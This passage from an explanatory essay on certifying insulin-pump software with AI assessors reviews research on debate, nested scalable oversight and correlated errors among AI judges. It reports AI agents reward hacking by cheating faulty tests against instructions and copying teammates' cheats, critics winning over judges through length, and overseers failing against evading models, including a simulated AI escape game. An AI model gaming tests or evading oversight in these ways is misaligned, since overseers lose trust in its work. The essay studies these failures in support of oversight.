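The premise of the 1979 paper is even truer of AI-written proofs, since nobody will read 17 million lines. Experts still accepted the Riemann proof within a day, relying on a social process that had examined the statement and the checkers. Mathematicians had vetted the definition, volunteers had compiled the code, and rival programmers had looked for bugs in one another's checkers. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that people have to examine something, but they can examine the statement and the checkers instead of the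 proof.

Their point about modified programs is much weaker now that an AI can attempt a new proof after every change. Their point about specifications still partly holds, given the 26,000 lines for Signal.

People learn less when nobody reads the proof. Claude agents took eleven days to write a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to do the same, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand*. A notified body doesn't need mathematical insight, only a reason to believe that the pump meets its specification. But engineers who spend years on a proof get to know the specification well, and may notice that it is wrong. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would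 probably cause lasting damage.

### Requirements that a proof covers only in part

Engineers can formally state the pump's dose limit and the rule that it must stop when the sensor reports a failure. There is no agreed formal statement of "the alarm wakes a sleeping patient", "the instructions are clear" or "the hazard analysis is complete". A formal statement can also contain a wrong number. A proof that no dose exceeds L is valid even if L would kill a child, so someone with the authority to choose L has to get it right.

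Neural networks are harder to verify. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a method called *Reluplex* to prove properties of networks for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 simple computing units, while large language models have billions of adjustable numbers. The inputs can also be hard to define. The aircraft networks took quantities such as distance and speed, so the researchers could define exactly which situations they cared about. Nobody can write an equally exact definition of every photograph that shows a pedestrian. If a neural network calculated the insulin dose, engineers could still prove that the last instruction keeps the dose within L, but not that the dose suits the patient.

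Fetzer's objection applies to the pump as a physical object. A proof about the commands sent to the motor doesn't show that insulin comes out, because the tube may be blocked. A proof that the pump stops when the sensor reports a failure doesn't help if a broken sensor keeps sending plausible readings. Engineers can add equations for the motor, the tube and the patient's body, but the theorem is then only as accurate as those equations, which engineers have to check against bench measurements and clinical data.

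## The case for ending the chain in human judgment

A proof checker can confirm that no dose exceeds the limit L, but somebody has to choose L. People who would end the chain in human judgment accept that nobody at the notified body can follow the pump's software in detail. Some would leave the checking to machines and reserve a few decisions for people. Others would keep people as judges of the software and have AI systems argue about it until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle.

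### Decisions that stay with people

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers software security, where models from the same family increasingly write code, defend it and attack it to find weaknesses. The usual argument for human oversight is that such work needs an independent check. Ghanem concedes that this argument supports independent assurance, of which human assurance is only one kind. Models from other developers can provide some independence, and code analysers and proof checkers can provide more because they don't share a language model's assumptions. People aren't automatically independent, since automation bias can lead a reviewer to adopt the AI's verdict. But Ghanem argues that people still have three functions even when machines do all the checking.

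People must decide what the specification should require. As with the sorting routine, a machine check can't make up for a gap in the specification. If the pump's specification doesn't cover the first hour after the wearer replaces the sensor, when readings are less accurate, the pump could pass every check and still give an overdose. Ghanem argues that only the people the system is for, or their organisation, are entitled to decide what it should do, though he doesn't claim that they will decide well.

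Somebody must also be accountable for the approval. Current rules make a named person or organisation responsible for an AI system's risks, never the system. Ghanem accepts that a country could change these rules. He adds that people take more care over a decision when they expect to have to justify it.

Finally, somebody must be able to halt the system. If an attacker corrupts training data that several AI assessors share, all their checks may fail at once, and only a control outside those assessors would still work. A simple fixed program could trigger the halt, but a person has to set its thresholds and decide whether to trust it.

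None of this requires a person to approve each finding. In Ghanem's scheme, an AI may attack an isolated copy of a system within limits a person has set, but it needs permission for each live target. A person must always decide whether to change the specification, accept the remaining risk or replace a model in any role. A notified body that adopted the scheme could let A1 examine modules unsupervised, but a person would have to approve a new version of A1.

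The pump is a hard case for this scheme because Ghanem's most important test for letting a machine act alone is whether people can undo the action. Nobody can take back insulin that is already in the body. Ghanem says physical systems would need separate treatment. Halting use of the pump is also difficult, because thousands of people may be wearing it by the time a notified body withdraws the certificate, and suddenly losing their insulin supply would also endanger them.

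### Endorsement and correctness

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the case for accountability more strongly. They argue that even if AI could verify its own work perfectly, high-stakes uses would need a person to endorse that work and take responsibility for it. On this view, A1 could not replace a person's signature, however low its miss rate. This would also justify the accreditation bodies' ban on delegating final decisions to AI.

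But knowing whom to blame doesn't make the software safer or give the notified body any reason to believe that the software meets the requirements.

Liu, Li and their co-authors also expect the person who endorses the work to understand it, but the notified body's staff cannot understand the whole pump. Their remedy is a short record, called a knowledge object, that contains a claim, the evidence for it, its limits and the names of those who validated it. An engineer might endorse the claim that module 14 stops the pump after a sensor failure, cite the bench results, and note that nobody has tested it with a low battery. Later reviewers could rely on the record without repeating the work. The researchers propose pilots to test whether such records reduce errors.

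Narrowing the human role therefore works only if the people who own the specification can notice what it leaves out and someone can halt the system before the harm spreads. For everything else, the notified body still needs machine checks with measured miss rates.

### A debate about one claim

The more ambitious proposal is to make people better judges. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested training AI systems through a game:

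1. Two AI systems receive the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements. Refuting one part of an argument is enough to defeat it.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each system learns to expose the other's errors.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, training should make honesty the best strategy. A notified body could also use debate directly to assess the pump's software, with a proposer defending it and a critic attacking it.

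*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute of this kind over a large change to a program. For the pump, the dispute might start from the requirement that dosing stops when the last glucose reading is more than ten minutes old. The proposer claims that the software meets this requirement. The critic objects that the function that calculates a reading's age fails around midnight. The proposer traces the function for a reading taken at 23:50 and checked at 00:10, and gets the correct age of 20 minutes. The critic accepts every step except a call to a time library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the pump contains an older version, which counts minutes from midnight. With that version, the function calculates the age as 10 − 1,430, or −1,420 minutes, so the software treats the reading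 as fresh and keeps dosing.

The judge can now look up the installed version and run that one call on a bench, without reading the rest of the software. If the critic is right, the pump has a dangerous fault. If not, the judge learns only that the critic's chosen objection failed, which is more reassuring the better the critic is at finding faults.

### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI supplies an answer with evidence that the judge can check, the class grows to NP. With a debate of polynomially many turns, it becomes PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For a question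 q and a judge H, the answer is yes if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, the proposer has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the critic replies (x₁), the proposer can answer with a statement x₂, and so on, until the judge says yes.

A judge can settle a dispute about a long simulation by checking a single step. A pump that updates its dose every five minutes makes 105,120 updates a year. Suppose the proposer states what the software's memory will contain after a simulated year with a given series of readings, and the critic disagrees. The proposer also states what it will contain halfway through, and the critic says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after 17 halvings only one update is left, which the judge can work out by hand. The method fails if the simulation involves chance.

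*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to look at very little of the debate. For any question that debate can settle in this model, the number of places the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

These results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge follows a suitable procedure without error. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and worry that human judges might believe whatever fits their existing opinions.

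### Flaws that neither debater can find

A critic with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Suppose a dishonest proposer claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test the number and learn that the claim is false, but finding the factors is far harder. The proposer divides the numbers up to the square root into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic has to choose an interval to challenge, and the proposer then divides that one into ten. A critic who guesses has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the interval containing the smaller factor in all six of the first six rounds. If any guess is wrong, the judge ends up checking a true statement and the dishonest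 proposer wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with a game in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. A prover divides its argument into smaller claims.
2. An estimator states how probable it is that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover divides that claim in turn, and the estimator gives new probabilities. If these conflict with the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover earns a reward in proportion to the conflict.
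5. At the last level, a person judges the claim that remains.

Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gets little reward. If the prover does the same at the next level, the error is at most 1 point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low with only moderately more computation than the prover.

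An honest prover, however, can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all of its 100 claims to be true, ρ is 100. If each of those claims had a 1% chance of being wrong and no two were ever wrong at once, the conclusion would always be wrong, because one of the claims would be.

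This is a serious limitation for certification, because the claim that none of the pump's 200 modules has a serious fault is true only if 200 smaller claims are all true. The game rejects provers who have only unstable arguments, even when their conclusions are correct, so a notified body that relied on it might refuse sound pumps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that machine-checked proofs could handle precise claims, leaving debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. The pump's clinical benefit would be one such conclusion.

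The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't show that the debate about a particular pump will end correctly. It assumes that the person at the last level judges correctly. A July 2026 revision fixed an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

### Experiments with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate and related methods on 507 people recruited online. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, and each participant chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

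| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, several judges voting | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped the judges, but the single adviser did not. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not significantly improve the results further. Even with the best method, people were wrong about a third of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. When people were at least 85% confident, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were made with that much confidence. A notified body's engineers should do better than members of the public, although the questions they face would also be harder.

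Style can also mislead judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure applies to tricks selected for their effect. This selection weakens the finding less than it might seem to, because training debaters to win also selects for effective tricks.

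### Experiments with weaker AI judges

Human judges are slow, so a certifier might prefer a trusted AI judge that is weaker than the debaters. When Carro and colleagues tested such judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution and also played a critic, which was free to agree or disagree. The weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with hearing only the proposer, debate raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference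 in two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's miss rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its false-alarm rate stayed about the same.

Debate helped when the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the unaided judge could, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This pattern rests on only five pairs, so it is just a plausible hypothesis. A notified body could test both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a debate. The test would take fairly little work, because rebuttals after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

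Training puts more pressure on the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems. A weaker AI judge, which stayed fixed during training, decided the rewards, and the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the team added a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the correct answers determined the rewards. But in early runs the critic learned to win the judge over simply by writing more, and the team had to limit critiques to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A 150-word limit, however, might prevent a critic from explaining a subtle dosing fault.

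### A chain of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled a chain in which a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. An overseer with rating E_G beats an AI that is trying to evade it, with rating E_H, with probability

1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

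An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. Each model also has a rating for general ability. The study assumes that skill at overseeing and skill at evading each rise linearly with general ability, between a floor and a ceiling. It also assumes that every step in the chain must succeed and that the steps are independent.

In the simplest case, one point of general ability adds one point to both skills. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final AI, and s the advantage an overseer has over an evader of equal general ability. With n equally spaced steps, the whole chain succeeds with probability

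[1 + 10^((D/n − s)/400)]⁻ⁿ.

The table applies this to a gap of 800 points.

| Levels of oversight | Success if s = 400 | Success if s = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27.0% | 0.03% |

Adding levels of oversight beyond the first helps only when overseers have an advantage, and in this case only up to four levels. More AI assessors are therefore useful only for tasks where finding a fault is easier than hiding it from an equally capable reviewer.

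Engels and colleagues estimated the real ratings from four games. For a rating gap of 400 points, the best chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of finding a hidden killer), 10.0% when overseers looked for malicious behaviour hidden in code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. The debate figure is hardly better than guessing. The code game most closely resembles certification. In that game, two levels of oversight worked best for a middle range of gaps, and one level worked best for large gaps.

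These percentages are rough. The models played the evader only because they were prompted to, and the study measured single steps, not whole chains. In the code game, the strongest evaders didn't win significantly more than half their games even against the weakest overseers. The models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

The results are much worse than Atkinson and Peijnenburg's 95% for an endless chain, mainly because one failed step makes the whole chain fail. In effect, this sets b, the chance that an assessor is fit when the one above it is not, to zero. That assumption is reasonable for an AI that is trying to escape, but too harsh for an AI assessor, which may be fit simply because its developers did good work.

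Debate and nested oversight both depend on an AI that can detect the fault. If the pump's designer and the critic come from the same base model, the critic may overlook what the designer overlooked. The judge would then read a well-argued debate that never mentions the fault.

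## Whether AI designers and AI assessors miss the same faults

A critic that overlooks the same faults as the designer would undermine other methods besides debate. A1's miss rate is measured on test material, so the measurement is too optimistic if the AI designer tends to make the faults that A1 tends to miss. An accreditation body that reviewed the measurement would find nothing wrong with it. A proof checker doesn't have a language model's tendencies, but an AI that looks for gaps in the specification does. Every chain that contains an AI assessor therefore depends on how strongly the designer's and the assessor's errors are correlated, meaning how much more often than chance predicts they fall on the same cases.

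### The escape rate

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee modelled what happens when separate teams write the same program. Some inputs are hard for everybody, so the programs fail together more often than their individual failure rates suggest. Ghanem adapts the model to a designer and an assessor. Let b(x) be the chance that the designer makes an error on case x, and t(x) the chance that the assessor misses that error. The escape rate, the chance that the designer errs and the assessor doesn't notice, is the average of b(x)t(x) over all cases:

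escape rate = E[bt] = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t).

E stands for the average. The first term is the product of the two average rates, which is the right answer only if the errors are independent. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if the assessor does worse on the cases where the designer does worse, and negative if it does better there.

Suppose half of the pump's modules do routine arithmetic and the other half deal with clocks and sensor timing. The designer makes an error in 1% of the routine modules and 19% of the timing modules. A1 misses 1% of the errors in routine modules and 39% of those in timing modules. Averaged across the two types, the designer's error rate is 10% and A1's miss rate is 20%, so if the two were independent, 2.0% of modules would have an error that A1 missed. The actual rate is (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.19 × 0.39)/2, or 3.7%. In a pump with 200 modules, A1 would miss errors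 in about seven modules instead of four.

Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio measures this by dividing the assessor's miss rate on the designer's own faults by its miss rate on faults planted independently of the designer. A ratio of 1 means independence. The three assessors below all miss 20% of faults spread evenly over the modules, but their misses are distributed differently across those modules.

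| Assessor | Miss rate, routine modules | Miss rate, timing modules | Escape rate | Coincident-failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak where the designer is weak | 1% | 39% | 3.7% | 1.9 |
| Equally good everywhere | 20% | 20% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| Weak where the designer is strong | 39% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.15 |

The result in the last row is better than independence would give. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that this can happen when managers make two teams use different methods, so that each team finds different cases hard. It can't happen in Eckhardt and Lee's original setting, because the same process produces both programs. The covariance is then a variance, which is never negative.

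A ratio above 1 can have two causes. The designer's remaining faults may be hard for any assessor to find, or this designer and this assessor may share a blind spot. The patient's risk is the same either way, but replacing A1 with a different assessor helps only in the second case.

### Chains with a shared weakness

The effect of correlated errors grows with the number of checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses an answer that must pass several AI checks in a row. In one example, half of the answers are correct before checking, and each check accepts all correct answers and, on average, 30% of wrong ones. If the checks err independently, 99.8% of the answers that pass five of them are correct. If two checks' verdicts on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, the figure falls to 95.3%, which means about 20 times as many wrong answers get through.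 The first check removes the errors that are easy to notice, so most of the errors left for later checks are ones that checks of this kind tend to miss.

More checks can't fix this if there are faults that no assessor in the family can detect. Suppose 10 of the pump's 200 modules are faulty, and no assessor built on A1's base model can detect the fault in one of them. Even if the notified body adds more of these assessors until they have caught the other nine, the 191 modules that pass will still include a faulty one.

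Extra checks can also do harm, because real assessors reject some sound items. In another of Han's examples, the checks accept correct answers more than twice as often as wrong ones on average, yet as more checks are added, the share of correct answers among those that pass eventually falls towards zero. This happens because wrong answers that nearly always pass are more common than correct answers that nearly always pass. All of Han's figures come from formulas and simulated data, so they show what a given correlation would do. The correlation itself has to be measured by experiment, and two verdicts on each of the designer's own errors are enough to estimate it.

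### Programs written separately

In a classic 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs, and versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

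Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding tools, which ran 23 models in total, and asked for the program in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test of 200 cases. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, but two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 115.

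Most of the overlap came from one geometric error. The specification requires the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program should find the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The mistake appeared in versions from different vendors' tools and in all three languages, though no version written with OpenAI's Codex failed at all.

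Ron and colleagues then combined the versions in threes and took the majority answer. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three. That drop overstates the benefit of voting, because one version with 10,469 failures accounts for over half of the single-version total. Without it, the mean for single versions is about 173. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 failed on about 416 inputs each, roughly as often as a typical faulty version. Voting removed the scattered errors but not the shared one when at least two of the three versions had it.

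A single old specification is a narrow test. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. About two-thirds of the pairs of solutions failed together on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. Taking the majority answer from five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all five solutions came from the same model, the majority answer achieved 24% of the possible gain. Varying the prompts made little difference.

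Nogueira and colleagues report a stronger correlation on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where their score rose from 2.04 to 3.39. Part of that rise is due to the number of tests, because the score grows with it and there were about twice as many edge-case tests. Converted to ordinary correlation coefficients, the two scores are roughly 0.68 and 0.77.

Both experiments compare two designers, and an assessor has a different job. But an assessor, like a designer, often has to work out for itself what the code should do. If A1 reads the specification and makes the same mistake of choosing the circle through all three points, it will pass the faulty version.

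### Panels of AI judges

There is more evidence on AI judges, language models that mark answers as right or wrong or pick the better of two. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate two models were, the more often they gave the same wrong answer, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

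Shared mistakes distort judging because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the marking key, models weaker than the judge scored higher than they should have, and models from the judge's own company often gained the most. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested nine judges on free-text answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the models' actual accuracy. They too found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

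A standard formula from survey statistics shows what correlation costs a panel. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, the panel is worth about

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. However many judges join, this never exceeds 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.39 even a hundred judges are worth fewer than 2.6.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and its best member's was 71.8%. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, measured 21 judges and found a similar number of effective votes, although that panel did beat each of its members.

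Many of those models are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent ones, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies. Each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, this means that when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time.

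| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Product labelling (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

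Errors in the benchmark's own labels may partly explain the high figure for the best models. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge is really wrong on another 4% of pairs, independently of the others. The judges would all tend to be marked wrong for judging the mislabelled pairs correctly, so the benchmark would record an accuracy of about 92% for each judge and an error correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of random label errors and found it small, but only for the ten weak judges, which were wrong on over a third of the pairs anyway. They also adjusted for how hard the weaker judges found each pair. This barely changed the result, which counts somewhat against label errors as the explanation. Settling the question would require rechecking the labels by hand.

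The same doubt applies to the claim that better models make more similar mistakes. As models improve on a fixed set of questions, a larger share of their recorded errors are really errors in the answer key. This affects the programming experiments less, because running the code shows whether it works. In those experiments, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, which contradicts the claim. However, the models they tested were well behind the leading ones of 2026. It is therefore still unclear whether capability itself makes errors more alike, but no study here found errors that were close to independent at any level of capability.

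### Models that check their own work

The certifier's problem is worse than a panel's if A1 and the designer are the same model or closely related, because a panel's judges all look at someone else's answer. By 2024, Panickssery and colleagues had shown that language models recognise their own texts and rate them more highly than human readers do. That finding concerned preferences more than errors. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of their own errors, although they could correct the same errors when they were presented as someone else's.

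The closest thing to a measured coincident-failure ratio comes from medicine. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged the wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had produced them. The researchers adjusted for how readily each judge accepted wrong answers and how easily each model's errors were accepted. After this adjustment, all six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those odds ratios, an assessor that misses 20% of other designers' faults would miss 37% to 68% of its own, giving a coincident-failure ratio between 1.8 and 3.4.

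Hiding the proposed answer didn't help much. When the models solved the question again without seeing it, they made the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time. Checking worked better when the model first named one visible feature that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival. A fresh session then looked for that feature without seeing either answer, and afterwards the model decided which answer the observation supported. This lowered the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that hid the answer. Every step used the same model, so changing the method can reduce a shared error even without changing the model. However, these were small models working on images, and the result may not hold for software.

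Work on mathematics and reasoning problems partly supports the idea that AI designers and AI assessors miss the same faults. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 21 models and found that the better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong solutions that it or a model from its own family had written. Using a checker from another family gave the largest gains. *Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests that strong designers' errors are hard to catch partly because strong models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, whereas weak models contradict themselves in ways any checker can spot.

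*Hard2Verify* (2025) is more encouraging. Three models solved hard mathematical problems and then checked their own solutions step by step. The share of steps they judged correctly was larger than the share they had got right. A checker that passed every step would judge correctly only the steps that were right, so the models must have flagged more wrong steps than correct ones. The comparison doesn't show how many errors they missed, or whether another model would have missed fewer.

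### Cross-model code review

Two studies from 2026 test the obvious remedy for software, having one company's model review another's code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, then submitted a final program without being able to run any code.

| Writer | Failing drafts | Fixed by Claude | Fixed by GPT | Working drafts | Broken by Claude | Broken by GPT |
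|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 26 | 21 | 83 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 106 | 3 | 13 |

The pass rate of GPT's drafts rose from 71.6% to 84.5% when GPT reviewed them and to 89.7% when Claude did. GPT's review lowered the pass rate of Claude's drafts from 91.4% to 82.8%, mostly by rewriting programs that already worked, and it fixed no more of Claude's failures than Claude's own review did. These results give limited support for reviewing with a different model, and the benefit depends on which model does the review.

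A simple comparison of these counts can also mislead. If we treat every failing draft that a reviewer didn't fix as a miss, Claude missed 70% of its own failures and 21% of GPT's, a ratio of 3.3, which looks like a serious blind spot. GPT missed 36% of its own failures and 70% of Claude's, a ratio of about 0.5, which would suggest that GPT reviews its own work better than Claude's. Claude's ten failures were probably just hard for both models. Separating a reviewer's blind spots from the difficulty of the failures takes many writers and many reviewers, as in Jin and Zhao's design, and far more than ten failures. Xiang and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the reviewer's ability from the pairing.

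In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) counted detected errors instead of repaired programs, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and documentation that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 64 (42.7%). If the two models had missed errors independently, the mixed pair should have found about 64%, so their misses overlapped more than chance would predict. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so here too the advantage may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models.

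Song reports that an audit of all 900 review sessions found a problem with one run of 30 same-model reviews. In that run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Nobody could confirm that a model had produced them, and Song excluded the run. The other same-model records, on which the main comparison depends, have no raw model output either, and Song calls them unverified rather than known to be clean. Song also excluded 14 cross-model sessions that had failed.

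The scoring has weaknesses too. A program matched findings to planted errors by line number and keywords, and nobody checked its matches by hand. The keywords were Korean, but 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors the same-model reviewer found. That would exaggerate the difference the study reports. The result justifies a cleaner experiment, but a certifier shouldn't base a staffing decision on it.

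### Cheating that spreads between agents

The correlation discussed so far comes from training, but it can also arise while the systems are in use, if they read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code failed. The agent could report the problem or, against its instructions, cheat by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test required.

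Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where submissions were not marked, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

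Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat the mark as permission, and many did cite the earlier acceptance in their written reasoning. Or the record may show them a method that works, which would explain why they also copied rejected cheats. Both probably contribute.

Models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes, however, that another 2026 study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so it would be rash to credit the vendor. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Copying also faded when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

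These agents were writing code, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often cheating would start by itself. But they suggest that A1 and A2 could lose whatever independence they had if A2 reads A1's accepted reviews before it starts, because it may learn what usually passes. A coincident-failure ratio measured on isolated assessors would not include this effect. A notified body could start each assessor in a fresh session, hide other assessors' verdicts from it, and delete bad examples from the shared record instead of only marking them as rejected.

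### What a different vendor changes

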